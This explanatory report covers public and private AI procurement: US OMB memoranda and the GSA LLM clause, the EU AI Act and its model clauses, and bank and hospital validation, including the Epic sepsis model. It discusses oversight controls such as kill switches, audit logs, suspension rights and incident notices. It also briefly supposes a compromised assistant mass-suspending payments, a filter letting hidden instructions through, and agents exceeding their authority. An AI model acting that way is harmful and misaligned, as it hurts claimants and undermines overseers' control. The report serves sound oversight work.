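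Cost to small firms is the hardest objection for a buyer to answer fully. The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, says that its members lack the legal staff to interpret vague duties and that strict terms favour large rivals. The expense of a test copy and a notice procedure is a far greater burden for a company with ten employees than for Microsoft. The agency can pay for its own tests, use a standard form that suppliers complete once for many customers, and ask for much less when it buys a tool that summarises public reports. But a bidder's small size isn't a good reason to lower the requirements for an assistant that handles 40,000 claimants' cases. A supplier of any size isn't ready to sell to a benefits agency if it doesn't know which model version it is running or which accounts its product uses.

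## What do United States government purchasing rules require?

US federal agencies don't have to negotiate all of these terms from scratch, because some are already government policy. Three OMB memoranda set rules that agencies must follow. M-25-21 (April 2025) covers how agencies use AI, M-25-22 (April 2025) covers how they buy it, and M-26-04 (December 2025) covers the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. The memoranda don't bind suppliers directly, but a supplier that signs a contract containing GSA's clause on language models (GSAR 552.239-7001) must comply with that clause.

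If the benefits agency were a federal agency and bought its assistant through GSA, all four would probably apply. They ask for different evidence.

| Rule | Model or deployed system? | Evidence it accepts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Deployed system, in one particular use | The agency's own tests, an impact assessment and a review by uninvolved staff | Before use, then at intervals |
| M-25-22 | Mainly the system on offer | Tests on the agency's data, demonstrations, supplier's documents | From solicitation to the end of the contract |
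| M-26-04 | Mainly the model | Supplier's documents | During the purchase |
| GSA clause | Both | Supplier's notices, records of the system's steps, subcontractors' attestations, government assessments | Mainly after award |

### Testing and monitoring under M-25-21

M-25-21 classifies AI by how the agency uses it. Its high-impact category covers decisions on access to benefits and decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person is involved in making them. Bidder B's assistant could therefore be high-impact even though a caseworker decides every suspension. The same model would not be high-impact in a tool that summarises public reports.

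Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, so a developer's benchmark scores would not be enough. If the agency can't access the model itself, it can send its own cases to the service and observe the output, or give the cases to the vendor and receive the results. The second option is much weaker because the vendor both sees and runs the test, and it fits poorly with M-25-22's advice to keep test data away from the vendor.

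The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers data quality, costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a plan for reassessing the AI. Someone in the agency who did not work on the project must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and give the people it affects a way to appeal.

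Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to the high-impact AI they were already using. They must stop any use that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement because meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, even though they can harm people.

M-25-21 comes closest of the four to requiring the right evidence, since it concerns one system in one use. Its weakness is that the agency largely judges itself. The agency decides whether the use is high-impact, chooses the pass mark and can waive the requirements. An agency under pressure to launch could formally meet every requirement with an easy test.

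### Contract terms and documents under M-25-22 and M-26-04

M-25-22 calls for contract terms that give agencies the right to monitor and independently evaluate an AI system, and that prevent suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. It also calls for suppliers to tell the agency before they add new AI features to a product. The memorandum has applied to new solicitations since October 2025, but it does not cover common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

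M-26-04 has a narrower purpose. It carries out a July 2025 executive order that, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty, and ideological neutrality means that it should not favour partisan views unless a user asks for them.

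The supplier provides the minimum documents required under M-26-04, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and the agency can meet the minimum without testing anything. These documents could help the benefits agency find out whether the model tends to invent facts. They would not show that the supplier's search software sometimes retrieves last year's benefit rules, which would make an accurate model give a wrong answer. To discover that fault, the agency would have to request the optional information about the supplier's own additions or detect it through the tests that M-25-21 requires.

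### How the GSA clause changed

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 6 March 2026, applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. It would have required suppliers to disclose their training methods and their systems' limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. It would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose, much like the freedom the Department of Defense had just demanded from Anthropic.

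Suppliers objected that the draft was too broad. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* highlights a ban on AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities. Modern software contains parts from many countries, so a supplier could have broken such a rule without knowing it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft would also have overridden a supplier's commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted.

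GSA had planned to add the clause in the next update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies buy from. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the clause to a later update and extended the comment period to 3 April.

GSA's revised draft of 17 June covered only large language models. It dropped the ban on foreign components and gave suppliers more protection for their intellectual property. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to correct a fault before ending a contract for cause.

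PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope, a phased introduction and relief for developers of open-weight models. A supplier may use an open-weight model without ever dealing with its developer, and would then struggle to impose contract duties on that developer. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

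GSA largely adopted this principle in the version it issued on 28 September. The June draft had set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The issued clause passes duties on to any subcontractor that works on the AI and handles government data. The change makes compliance easier, but it can leave out the company that knows most about the model. If a cloud company runs the benefits assistant's model and the developer never receives the agency's data, the clause might not require the developer to report a newly discovered flaw.

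GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that such a deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or incorporates it into the regulations. The clause was available for immediate use and became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Contracting officers decide whether to use it in existing contracts.

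### Which purchases the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The benefits assistant clearly meets both conditions. FedScoop notes that the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, so it may apply to some office software that M-25-22 excludes.

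The March draft would probably have covered a program that scores claims for signs of fraud without using a language model. The issued clause doesn't, even though a wrong score could harm a claimant as much as a wrong recommendation from the assistant. M-25-21 still applies if the agency's use of the program is high-impact.

The clause generally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. If the benefits agency hired a company to review appeals, and the company's staff used a chatbot to summarise the files, the clause would probably not apply unless the contracting officer said otherwise. Other contract terms on data protection would still apply. But the claimants' cases would depend on an AI system that the agency hadn't bought and might not know about, so the agency should ask all contractors that handle cases whether they use AI.

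### Oversight and records of the system's steps

The part of the clause that deals most directly with the deployed system requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the use named in the contract, as MeriTalk quotes it. It assigns this duty to "the LLM", but a language model can't provide an approval screen or an audit trail by itself, so the supplier has to build these into the system around the model.

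An agency and its supplier may disagree about what is "commercially reasonable". The supplier could argue that a control to end a single session is too expensive and that switching off the whole service is enough. The agency can prevent this by describing the controls it needs in its solicitation, when bidders can still include them in the price.

If the system reasons, retrieves documents or takes actions before it responds, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. If the product has a screen, users can see the summary there. The agency's software can also collect it through a documented connection, which gives access to an audit trail as well. For example, a caseworker could see that the assistant had opened two medical letters, searched the benefit rules and drafted a suspension.

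The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. Suppliers wanted to keep that reasoning private, and the agency loses little, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. A record of actions is more useful, since a technician can compare it with the payment system's log. That comparison is still necessary because the clause covers only the steps that the system records, so the summary would omit any action that the supplier's software failed to record.

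The agency has a further reason to obtain its own copy of the logs. Mondaq points out that the issued clause doesn't count metadata and logs as model output. A supplier could therefore argue that the government's rights to own its data and export it at the end of a contract don't cover the logs.

### Government assessments and suspension

The government may run automated assessments to find out whether the model is biased, truthful and safe and whether it produces "unsolicited ideological content". It may also assess "other factors" of its own choosing. The clause takes precedence over a supplier's commercial terms, so it would presumably override a standard ban on testing, like the one the law school nearly accepted.

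An automated assessment works much like a benchmark. It would be a good way to check whether a new model version still answers questions about benefit rules accurately, but it would show little about caseworkers' decisions or the assistant's permissions. The phrase "other factors" may be broad enough to let the benefits agency test the system on its own past cases, but it would be safer for the contract to state that right explicitly.

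Some people outside the industry also worry about the reference to ideological content. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports evaluating models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. A contractor can't design a product to pass an assessment of something undefined. An official could also use the phrase to penalise accurate answers that the administration dislikes.

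GSA removed most of the June draft's language on unbiased AI. That draft required suppliers to ensure that a model was truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". The issued clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Suppliers must still provide documentation on the unbiased AI principles on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thinks the shorter text leaves less opportunity for political misuse but still gives officials some room to pressure a vendor.

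The new wording is fairer to suppliers, because nobody can guarantee that a language model is always truthful. But it commits them only to reasonable efforts, so a supplier could comply and still deliver an assistant that gets 3% of appeal deadlines wrong. If the agency needs a maximum error rate, it has to set one itself.

GSA strengthened the government's right to suspend use of a model. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be a performance problem. The issued clause allows it "at any time", so the benefits agency could stop the assistant as soon as it suspected a fault and investigate afterwards.

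This gives the agency the right to stop the assistant but doesn't provide a way to do it. If the agency ends the contract because the supplier is at fault, the clause caps what the supplier owes for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

### Notices of changes and incidents

The clause sets different deadlines for reporting different kinds of information. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of them, and FedScoop describes the seven-day deadline.

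| Event | Deadline for telling the government | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before | The supplier moves the assistant to a newer model |
| A developer or other provider retires a model | 5 business days after it tells the supplier | The developer announces the end of the current version |
| A material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or reduces performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days | A new filter lets more hidden instructions through |
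| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the supplier has actual knowledge of it | A subcontractor trains a model on claimants' files |
| A security incident that may affect government data | As soon as possible, at most 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | A stranger gains access to case files |

The 30 days leave just enough time for the benefits agency to repeat its tests, but the rule on model retirements is less certain to help. If the developer gives the supplier 60 days' notice, the agency will still have about 53 days after it is told. If the developer gives only 14 days' notice, the agency could have a week left, which is too short to test a replacement, even though the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the successor model.

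The seven-day rule is the only one of the five that concerns weaker safeguards. The assistant handles more than 9,000 cases in seven days. If a change doubled the rate of wrong recommendations from the 388 a month in the earlier example, about 90 more claimants would receive a wrong recommendation by the end of the week. An agency with a high-impact system has good reason to negotiate for notice before such a change, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

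The rule also shares a weakness with the European Commission's definition of a substantial modification. It applies only to a change that "materially increases" bias or does comparable damage, so a supplier that edits the assistant's instructions without testing them may sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

The deadline for violations creates a similar problem. The 72 hours start when the supplier actually knows about the violation, so a careless supplier has no reason to look for one. The contract could instead start the 72 hours when a reasonably careful supplier should have known.

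The June draft would have required suppliers to report incidents anywhere in the supply chain of companies that handle government data. GSA narrowed this to incidents that involve the model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Suppliers may also reuse reports they already file under other federal cybersecurity rules if these contain the same information and go to the contracting officer at the same time. This avoids duplicate work without depriving the agency of important information.

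The definition still concerns security, so misleading letters probably count only if the agency's contract lists them. A faulty suspension is harder to classify because it changes a payment record. Even for a true security incident, the 72-hour deadline is long enough for a compromised assistant to stop 17,280 payments at four suspensions a minute.

### What the clause leaves to the buyer

The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mainly protects government data. Suppliers must keep that data separate from other customers' data, use it only for the contract and delete it when the contract ends. They must also check the subcontractors that handle it, and may use attestations and existing security certificates to do so.

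The terms that Legal 500, Mondaq and MeriTalk describe do not include an acceptance test, a maximum error rate or a copy of the system for the agency to attack. They also do not require a list of the accounts and permissions that the assistant uses, proof that it cannot take a prohibited action, or a timed exercise in stopping it. A supplier could comply with all of these terms while its assistant still had an unintended permission to suspend payments.

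The omissions are partly deliberate. GSA's clause has to suit both a chatbot that answers questions about office supplies and an assistant that handles benefit claims, and a compulsory randomised trial would make no sense for the chatbot. M-25-21 partly makes up for the omissions by requiring agencies to test high-impact uses, and M-25-22 directs them to secure the access they need. The agency then has to turn these general duties into specific contract terms, such as a requirement to provide a test copy, because OMB's instructions to the agency don't bind the supplier.

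The clause does require the supplier to provide guidance, documentation and the technical capability if meeting a requirement depends on how the agency configures the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley Rein. The benefits agency could use this duty to ask for instructions on limiting the assistant's access or turning on its audit trail. It should ask before accepting the assistant, when the supplier has the strongest reason to answer fully.

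The supplier's duty to delete data can also destroy evidence. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and the customised parts of the system, including any model it has fine-tuned for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The supplier must preserve material about a security incident for 90 days, but a claimant's appeal may take longer. Before the contract ends, the agency should export what it needs and order the supplier in writing to keep anything relevant to open appeals.

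The text may change again. GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has not given dates. Will reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements but still thinks parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the proposal.

GSA set 6 November as the date for the update that adds the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule. It changes existing schedule contracts through mass modifications, so for a while two agencies could buy the same assistant under different terms. Before placing an order, the benefits agency should check which version of the clause, if any, the supplier's contract contains.

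## What do purchasing rules in Europe and other countries require?

If the benefits agency were in the European Union, the AI Act would place duties directly on the companies behind its assistant, whereas US rules mostly apply to suppliers through their contracts. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, and for high-risk systems, which would include the benefits assistant. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, notes that duties can apply to both the model and the system.

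### Duties for models and duties for systems

The developer answers for the model. The system's provider, which is usually the supplier, answers for the assistant built on it.

| | General-purpose model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Documented evaluation results; further evaluations if the model poses systemic risk | Accuracy, robustness and security suited to the intended purpose |
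| Risk management | Only for systemic risk | Throughout the system's life |
| Logging | No general duty | Automatic logs of events |
| After release | Incident reports, if the model poses systemic risk | Monitoring after sale and incident reports |
| Start date | August 2025 for new models | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it is powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The online guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as more than 10^25 computing operations in training. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. A developer could do all of this well without checking whether the model can do a particular task, such as reading a benefit file.

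The duties for high-risk systems are closer to what the agency needs to know, because they concern a particular use. But the supplier will generally judge for itself whether it has met them. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including decisions on benefits. Only biometric systems on that list can currently require an outside assessor, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). When the duties begin, a declaration that the benefits assistant complies will therefore rest on the supplier's own assessment, although a false declaration could bring a fine.

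The agency will have its own duties, including the monitoring and suspension duties described earlier. As a public body, it must also assess how the assistant would affect fundamental rights before first using it.

### What the developer has to pass on

Developers prepare separate information for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the main rule on models, requires developers to record how they trained and tested a model, including the evaluation results. They must give this record to regulators on request.

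The developer must give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, but it may hold back trade secrets. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model, its permitted uses and the size of input it accepts, but not the evaluation results.

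An agency that only uses the finished system has no right to either set of information under Article 53. Suppose the developer knows that its model often misreads handwritten dates. The developer should tell the supplier, but the agency will find out only if the supplier passes this on. From December 2027, the supplier's instructions for use will have to describe known circumstances that affect the assistant's accuracy. Until then, the agency needs a contract term that requires the same description.

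A supplier that builds on a free, open-source model may have less information to pass on, because Article 53 exempts developers of such models from both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the supplier and any company that provides it with a model, tool or other component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to make breaches of this duty subject to fines, according to the text of the amending law reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This answers part of the American trade associations' complaint that a small supplier can't make a large developer cooperate. But the Act doesn't specify the agreement's contents in detail, so the developer can still offer standard terms.

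An agency can also become the provider of a high-risk system without intending to. If it buys a general writing assistant and its technicians set it up to recommend suspensions, the product's purpose has changed, and the agency may take on the provider's duties. The original company must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the standard terms could be enough to specify this, so the agency should read them before its technicians start work.

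### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Omnibus moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems used for the purposes in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies.

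Some systems will be exempt for even longer. If a supplier sells the first copy of a system in the EU before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppose a supplier sells its first benefits assistant in November 2027 and the agency buys another copy in January 2028. Because the product is intended for public authorities, the supplier and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030. In the 31 months between that purchase and the deadline, the assistant would handle 1.24 million cases. A private insurer that bought a system first sold before the duties began would have no deadline.

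The agency can avoid this gap by writing the later duties into its contract now. The contract could require logs, accuracy tests and a stop control from the first day of use, whatever grace period the supplier has. It should specify that replacing the model counts as a significant change, because a supplier might argue that a newer model leaves the design unchanged. The contract price should cover full compliance by December 2027. Otherwise the supplier could ask for more money, or withdraw the product, once the agency depends on it.

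A supplier can keep a log or have its assistant tested on 4,000 case files without waiting for a European standard, though it can reasonably object that nobody can promise to meet technical standards that don't exist yet. A contract also gives the agency its own remedies, whereas a fine under the Act goes to a public treasury and doesn't repair the assistant.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how suppliers should plan their monitoring after sale. The duties begin for the benefits assistant three months after that deadline, so waiting for the guidance would leave little time to prepare.

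### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can start from the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which has a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for others and a commentary. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion piece from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that private companies will draw on the clauses too.

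Many terms in the high-risk version concern the system in use, but several leave the decisive judgement to the supplier.

| Subject | What the buyer gets | What depends on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests in the buyer's own environment, on request | The supplier runs the tests, and may choose the pass marks if the contract doesn't |
| Risk | A written record of risks and tests, kept up to date | The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
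| Compliance | An assessment before delivery and after a substantial modification | The supplier assesses itself |
| Logs | Automatic logs, handed over when the contract ends | Access before then, unless the buyer selects an optional term |
| Oversight | Ways to override the system, and a stop button or similar procedure | How these work, unless the buyer specifies it in Annex F |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate level" | What counts as appropriate, if Annex G is blank |

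The strongest term is the right to audit. The agency or an independent auditor can interview the supplier's staff, visit its offices and publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't correct the faults in the time allowed, it is in default. The agency pays for the auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but it owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. The clauses allow one audit a year plus one for any substantial modification, so an agency that audits in March may have no right to another audit in June if errors start appearing in letters.

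The 2025 version counts a change as a substantial modification only if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in its first assessment. A supplier that lists "future model versions" as a planned change could replace the model without triggering a new assessment or an extra audit. The technical documentation has to describe planned changes, and the agency should read that list before accepting the assistant.

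Another weak point is that the definition of delivery depends on the supplier. Delivery happens when the supplier tells the agency that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use, so an agency that pays on delivery, before its acceptance test, would be relying on the supplier's statement.

The definition of a system's intended purpose helps the buyer because it includes uses described in "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a salesperson has told the agency that the assistant can handle letters in Polish, the supplier has to test it for that use.

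The clauses are a poor fit for some products built on another company's model. Their article on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used to develop the system, but the supplier of such a product can't check a promise about all of that data. The agency should therefore limit the promise to the supplier's own data and ask separately for what the model's developer has disclosed.

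Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, from an American lawyers' association, claims that using the high-risk version ensures alignment with all regulatory requirements. This is too generous, because an agency could sign the clauses with the annexes on accuracy and oversight still blank. Sanchez-Graells, a procurement-law scholar, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" for this reason. No single figure would suit every product, so the Commission couldn't simply have filled in the blank. His suggestion of a library of worked-out options for the annexes is more practical. For the benefits assistant, the accuracy annex could use the pass mark calculated earlier:

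*The assembled assistant makes no more than 29 wrong recommendations to suspend a payment in 4,000 closed cases that the agency has drawn at random and not shown to the supplier.*

The agency should also select the optional terms it needs. One requires the supplier to help with the fundamental rights assessment, which the agency can hardly complete alone. Another requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

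Sanchez-Graells doubts that contracts can do this at all. He examined another set of clauses, from the Society for Computers & Law, that include an off switch and a duty to return to an earlier version when the current one malfunctions. But many of the other duties in these clauses depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties must define themselves. Suppliers usually have more bargaining power, so one could accept terms that favour the customer and then weaken them through the definition. He would prefer binding public standards that contracts could refer to. These would help small agencies most, but the delay to the AI Act shows how long they can take. In the meantime, an agency with a precise test in its contract depends much less on how good practice is defined.

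### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments to involve their commercial staff from the start and to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

Britain's more distinctive requirement is that central government departments publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. Each record describes the tool's purpose, its supplier, the data it uses and how people review its output. A British benefits agency could use these records to find the supplier's earlier customers and ask them what went wrong. But departments write their own records, so a department may truthfully report that a caseworker reviews every suspension without revealing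 that caseworkers almost never disagree with the assistant.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems used by federal departments, including those that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A supplier therefore could not avoid the directive by having a caseworker approve each suspension. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

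The directive also requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, including released versions, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. Earlier versions matter because a claimant's appeal may concern a decision from two years ago, and a test of today's version could give a different answer. The right may be hard to exercise if a company other than the supplier runs the underlying model and has since retired it, so a Canadian department would still need good logs.

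Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that government buyers can add to their contracts. The clauses cover both AI that the government buys and AI that a seller uses while providing a service. GSA's clause generally leaves out the second kind. Under the Australian clauses, a contractor could have to disclose that its staff use a chatbot on appeal files.

The same agency's 2025 technical standard for AI covers a system from design to decommissioning. This helps a buyer prepare early for withdrawing the system. The benefits agency would have to think about closing accounts and keeping records while the supplier is still willing to help.

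### From general rules to tender requirements

All these rules leave the buyer to turn broad duties into requirements that a bidder can meet or fail. IEEE 3119-2025, the voluntary purchasing standard mentioned earlier, offers a procedure for this. Under it, the buyer evaluates the vendor and the product separately, so a supplier's sound finances and security certificates would not make up for poor results on case files. But the standard doesn't supply a pass mark for a benefits assistant. It is also too new for many contracts to have gone through all its stages, so there is little evidence yet on whether it leads to better purchases.

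Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, concentrate on how people work with the system. They combined earlier research on human-AI interaction, responsible AI, software requirements and public procurement into five kinds of requirement:

- **Transparency:** what the system must explain, to whom and when
- **Oversight:** which decisions need a person's approval, and how staff can override or suspend the system
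- **Competence and workload:** what training staff receive, and how much the system may demand of them when time is short
- **Traceability:** which inputs, outputs, versions and human decisions the system records
- **Predictability:** who approves updates, and how users learn that the system's behaviour has changed

The paper is conceptual. The researchers did not examine a sample of tenders or interview buyers, so their statement that tenders rarely contain such requirements rests on other people's research. They leave testing to future work, and the paper does not show whether the five categories improve a purchase.

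The method is still helpful for filling a blank annex on oversight. Abbasi and colleagues turn a principle into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and then into a contract clause. The clause can set a minimum requirement, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition for acceptance. For human control, the benefits agency could use all three. It could require every bidder to let caseworkers override each recommendation, and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Bids would score higher if the screen showed caseworkers the evidence they need to disagree. Before the agency accepted the assistant, caseworkers would try it on realistic files.

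The last of these matters because, as Abbasi and colleagues warn, a control can be unusable if the interface is poor or staff have too little time. The agency could give 20 caseworkers 30 files each to review at their normal pace, and plant a wrong recommendation in three of each person's files. If they caught 30 of the 60 errors, the agency should postpone the launch, even if the override button worked every time.

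## What do banks, hospitals and other private buyers require?

A private company in the United States has no general duty to test an AI system before using it, or to publish anything about it. Large suppliers usually offer standard terms, which may forbid testing, as a law school found when it bought an AI platform. A company may also acquire AI without setting out to buy it. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, points out that suppliers build AI into the personnel and customer software that organisations already use, and often update it without notice. Private buyers gather evidence mainly because sector regulators, insurers or their own customers press them to, and banks have the longest experience of this.

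### Purchased models at banks

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models that produce estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking whether the model performs as expected and where it is unreliable. Under the guidance, reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness, including its assumptions and the choice of data. They also compare its output with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis, and then keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed.

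Outcomes analysis works even on a model that the bank can't inspect. Suppose a purchased model predicts that 2% of a bank's 5,000 new borrowers will default, and 150 do instead of 100. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the number by more than about 20, so the model is probably too optimistic. The bank can raise the model's estimates by half until the supplier corrects the model. But defaults aren't independent in a recession, when many borrowers can default at once. The bank also sees repayments only from people it lent to, so it can't tell from this analysis whether the model rejected good applicants.

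Under the guidance, the same principles apply even when a supplier withholds its code, data or methods. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product and try to understand its design, development data and performance. If the theory behind a model is hard to examine, comparing it with other models may be more practical. The guidance doesn't call for a bank to reject a model whose supplier explains too little. It isn't enforceable, but regulators can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

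Separate guidance from June 2023 covers all types of bank suppliers. RegReport (2023) describes it as a set of principles that banks adapt to their own circumstances. In May 2026, four trade groups made joint recommendations on the future of supplier risk management, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) still listed the 2023 guidance on its website that November.

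### What bank examiners ask about AI agents

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a traditional credit score but not a bank's customer-service assistant. The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the administration's new name for AI.

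Under the OCC's framework, examiners may consider what happens if the system fails, whether the bank can reverse its actions, how much it does without a person, and what it has permission to do. This is unusually close to what a buyer needs to know about a deployed system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an OCC example in which a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system that keeps changing.

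The suggested controls include minimal permissions, limits on how often the system can act, kill switches and fallback procedures that the bank has tested. Human reviewers should have the time and authority to stop an action. The OCC also considers "fourth-party" AI, where a bank's supplier relies on a model from a company the bank has no contract with, but the bank remains accountable for the result.

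The OCC's framework is not compulsory. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Departing from it is not in itself grounds for a formal demand for correction, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), but the laws on lending, payments and consumer protection apply whether or not a bank uses AI.

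Examiners can still question a bank about its AI systems. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, lists some questions US regulators have been asking: what keeps agents from exceeding their authority, whether the bank can audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down. A bank that expects these questions has good reason to ask its supplier first, which gives suppliers with many bank customers a reason to prepare proper answers.

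Many banks may not be ready to handle AI failures. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US bankers said their institutions were least prepared on kill-switch procedures or on reporting AI failures to regulators. The figure combines the two subjects, and "least prepared" only compares them with other tasks, so it doesn't mean 72% of banks have no way to stop a model.

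### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned early that a purchased model can perform much worse than its developer's figures suggest. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although there was little public, independent evidence of its accuracy.

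Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They compared the model's scores, updated every 15 minutes, with whether the patient developed sepsis. Their main measure was the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the model achieved 0.63 in this test.

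The practical results were worse than that figure may suggest. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the gap probably arose because Epic relied partly on billing codes to define sepsis when it developed the model, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about one hospital's results, but it also implies that the accuracy Epic published was a poor guide to how an untuned copy would perform.

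Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. This was sensible, but it gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence about the model at another.

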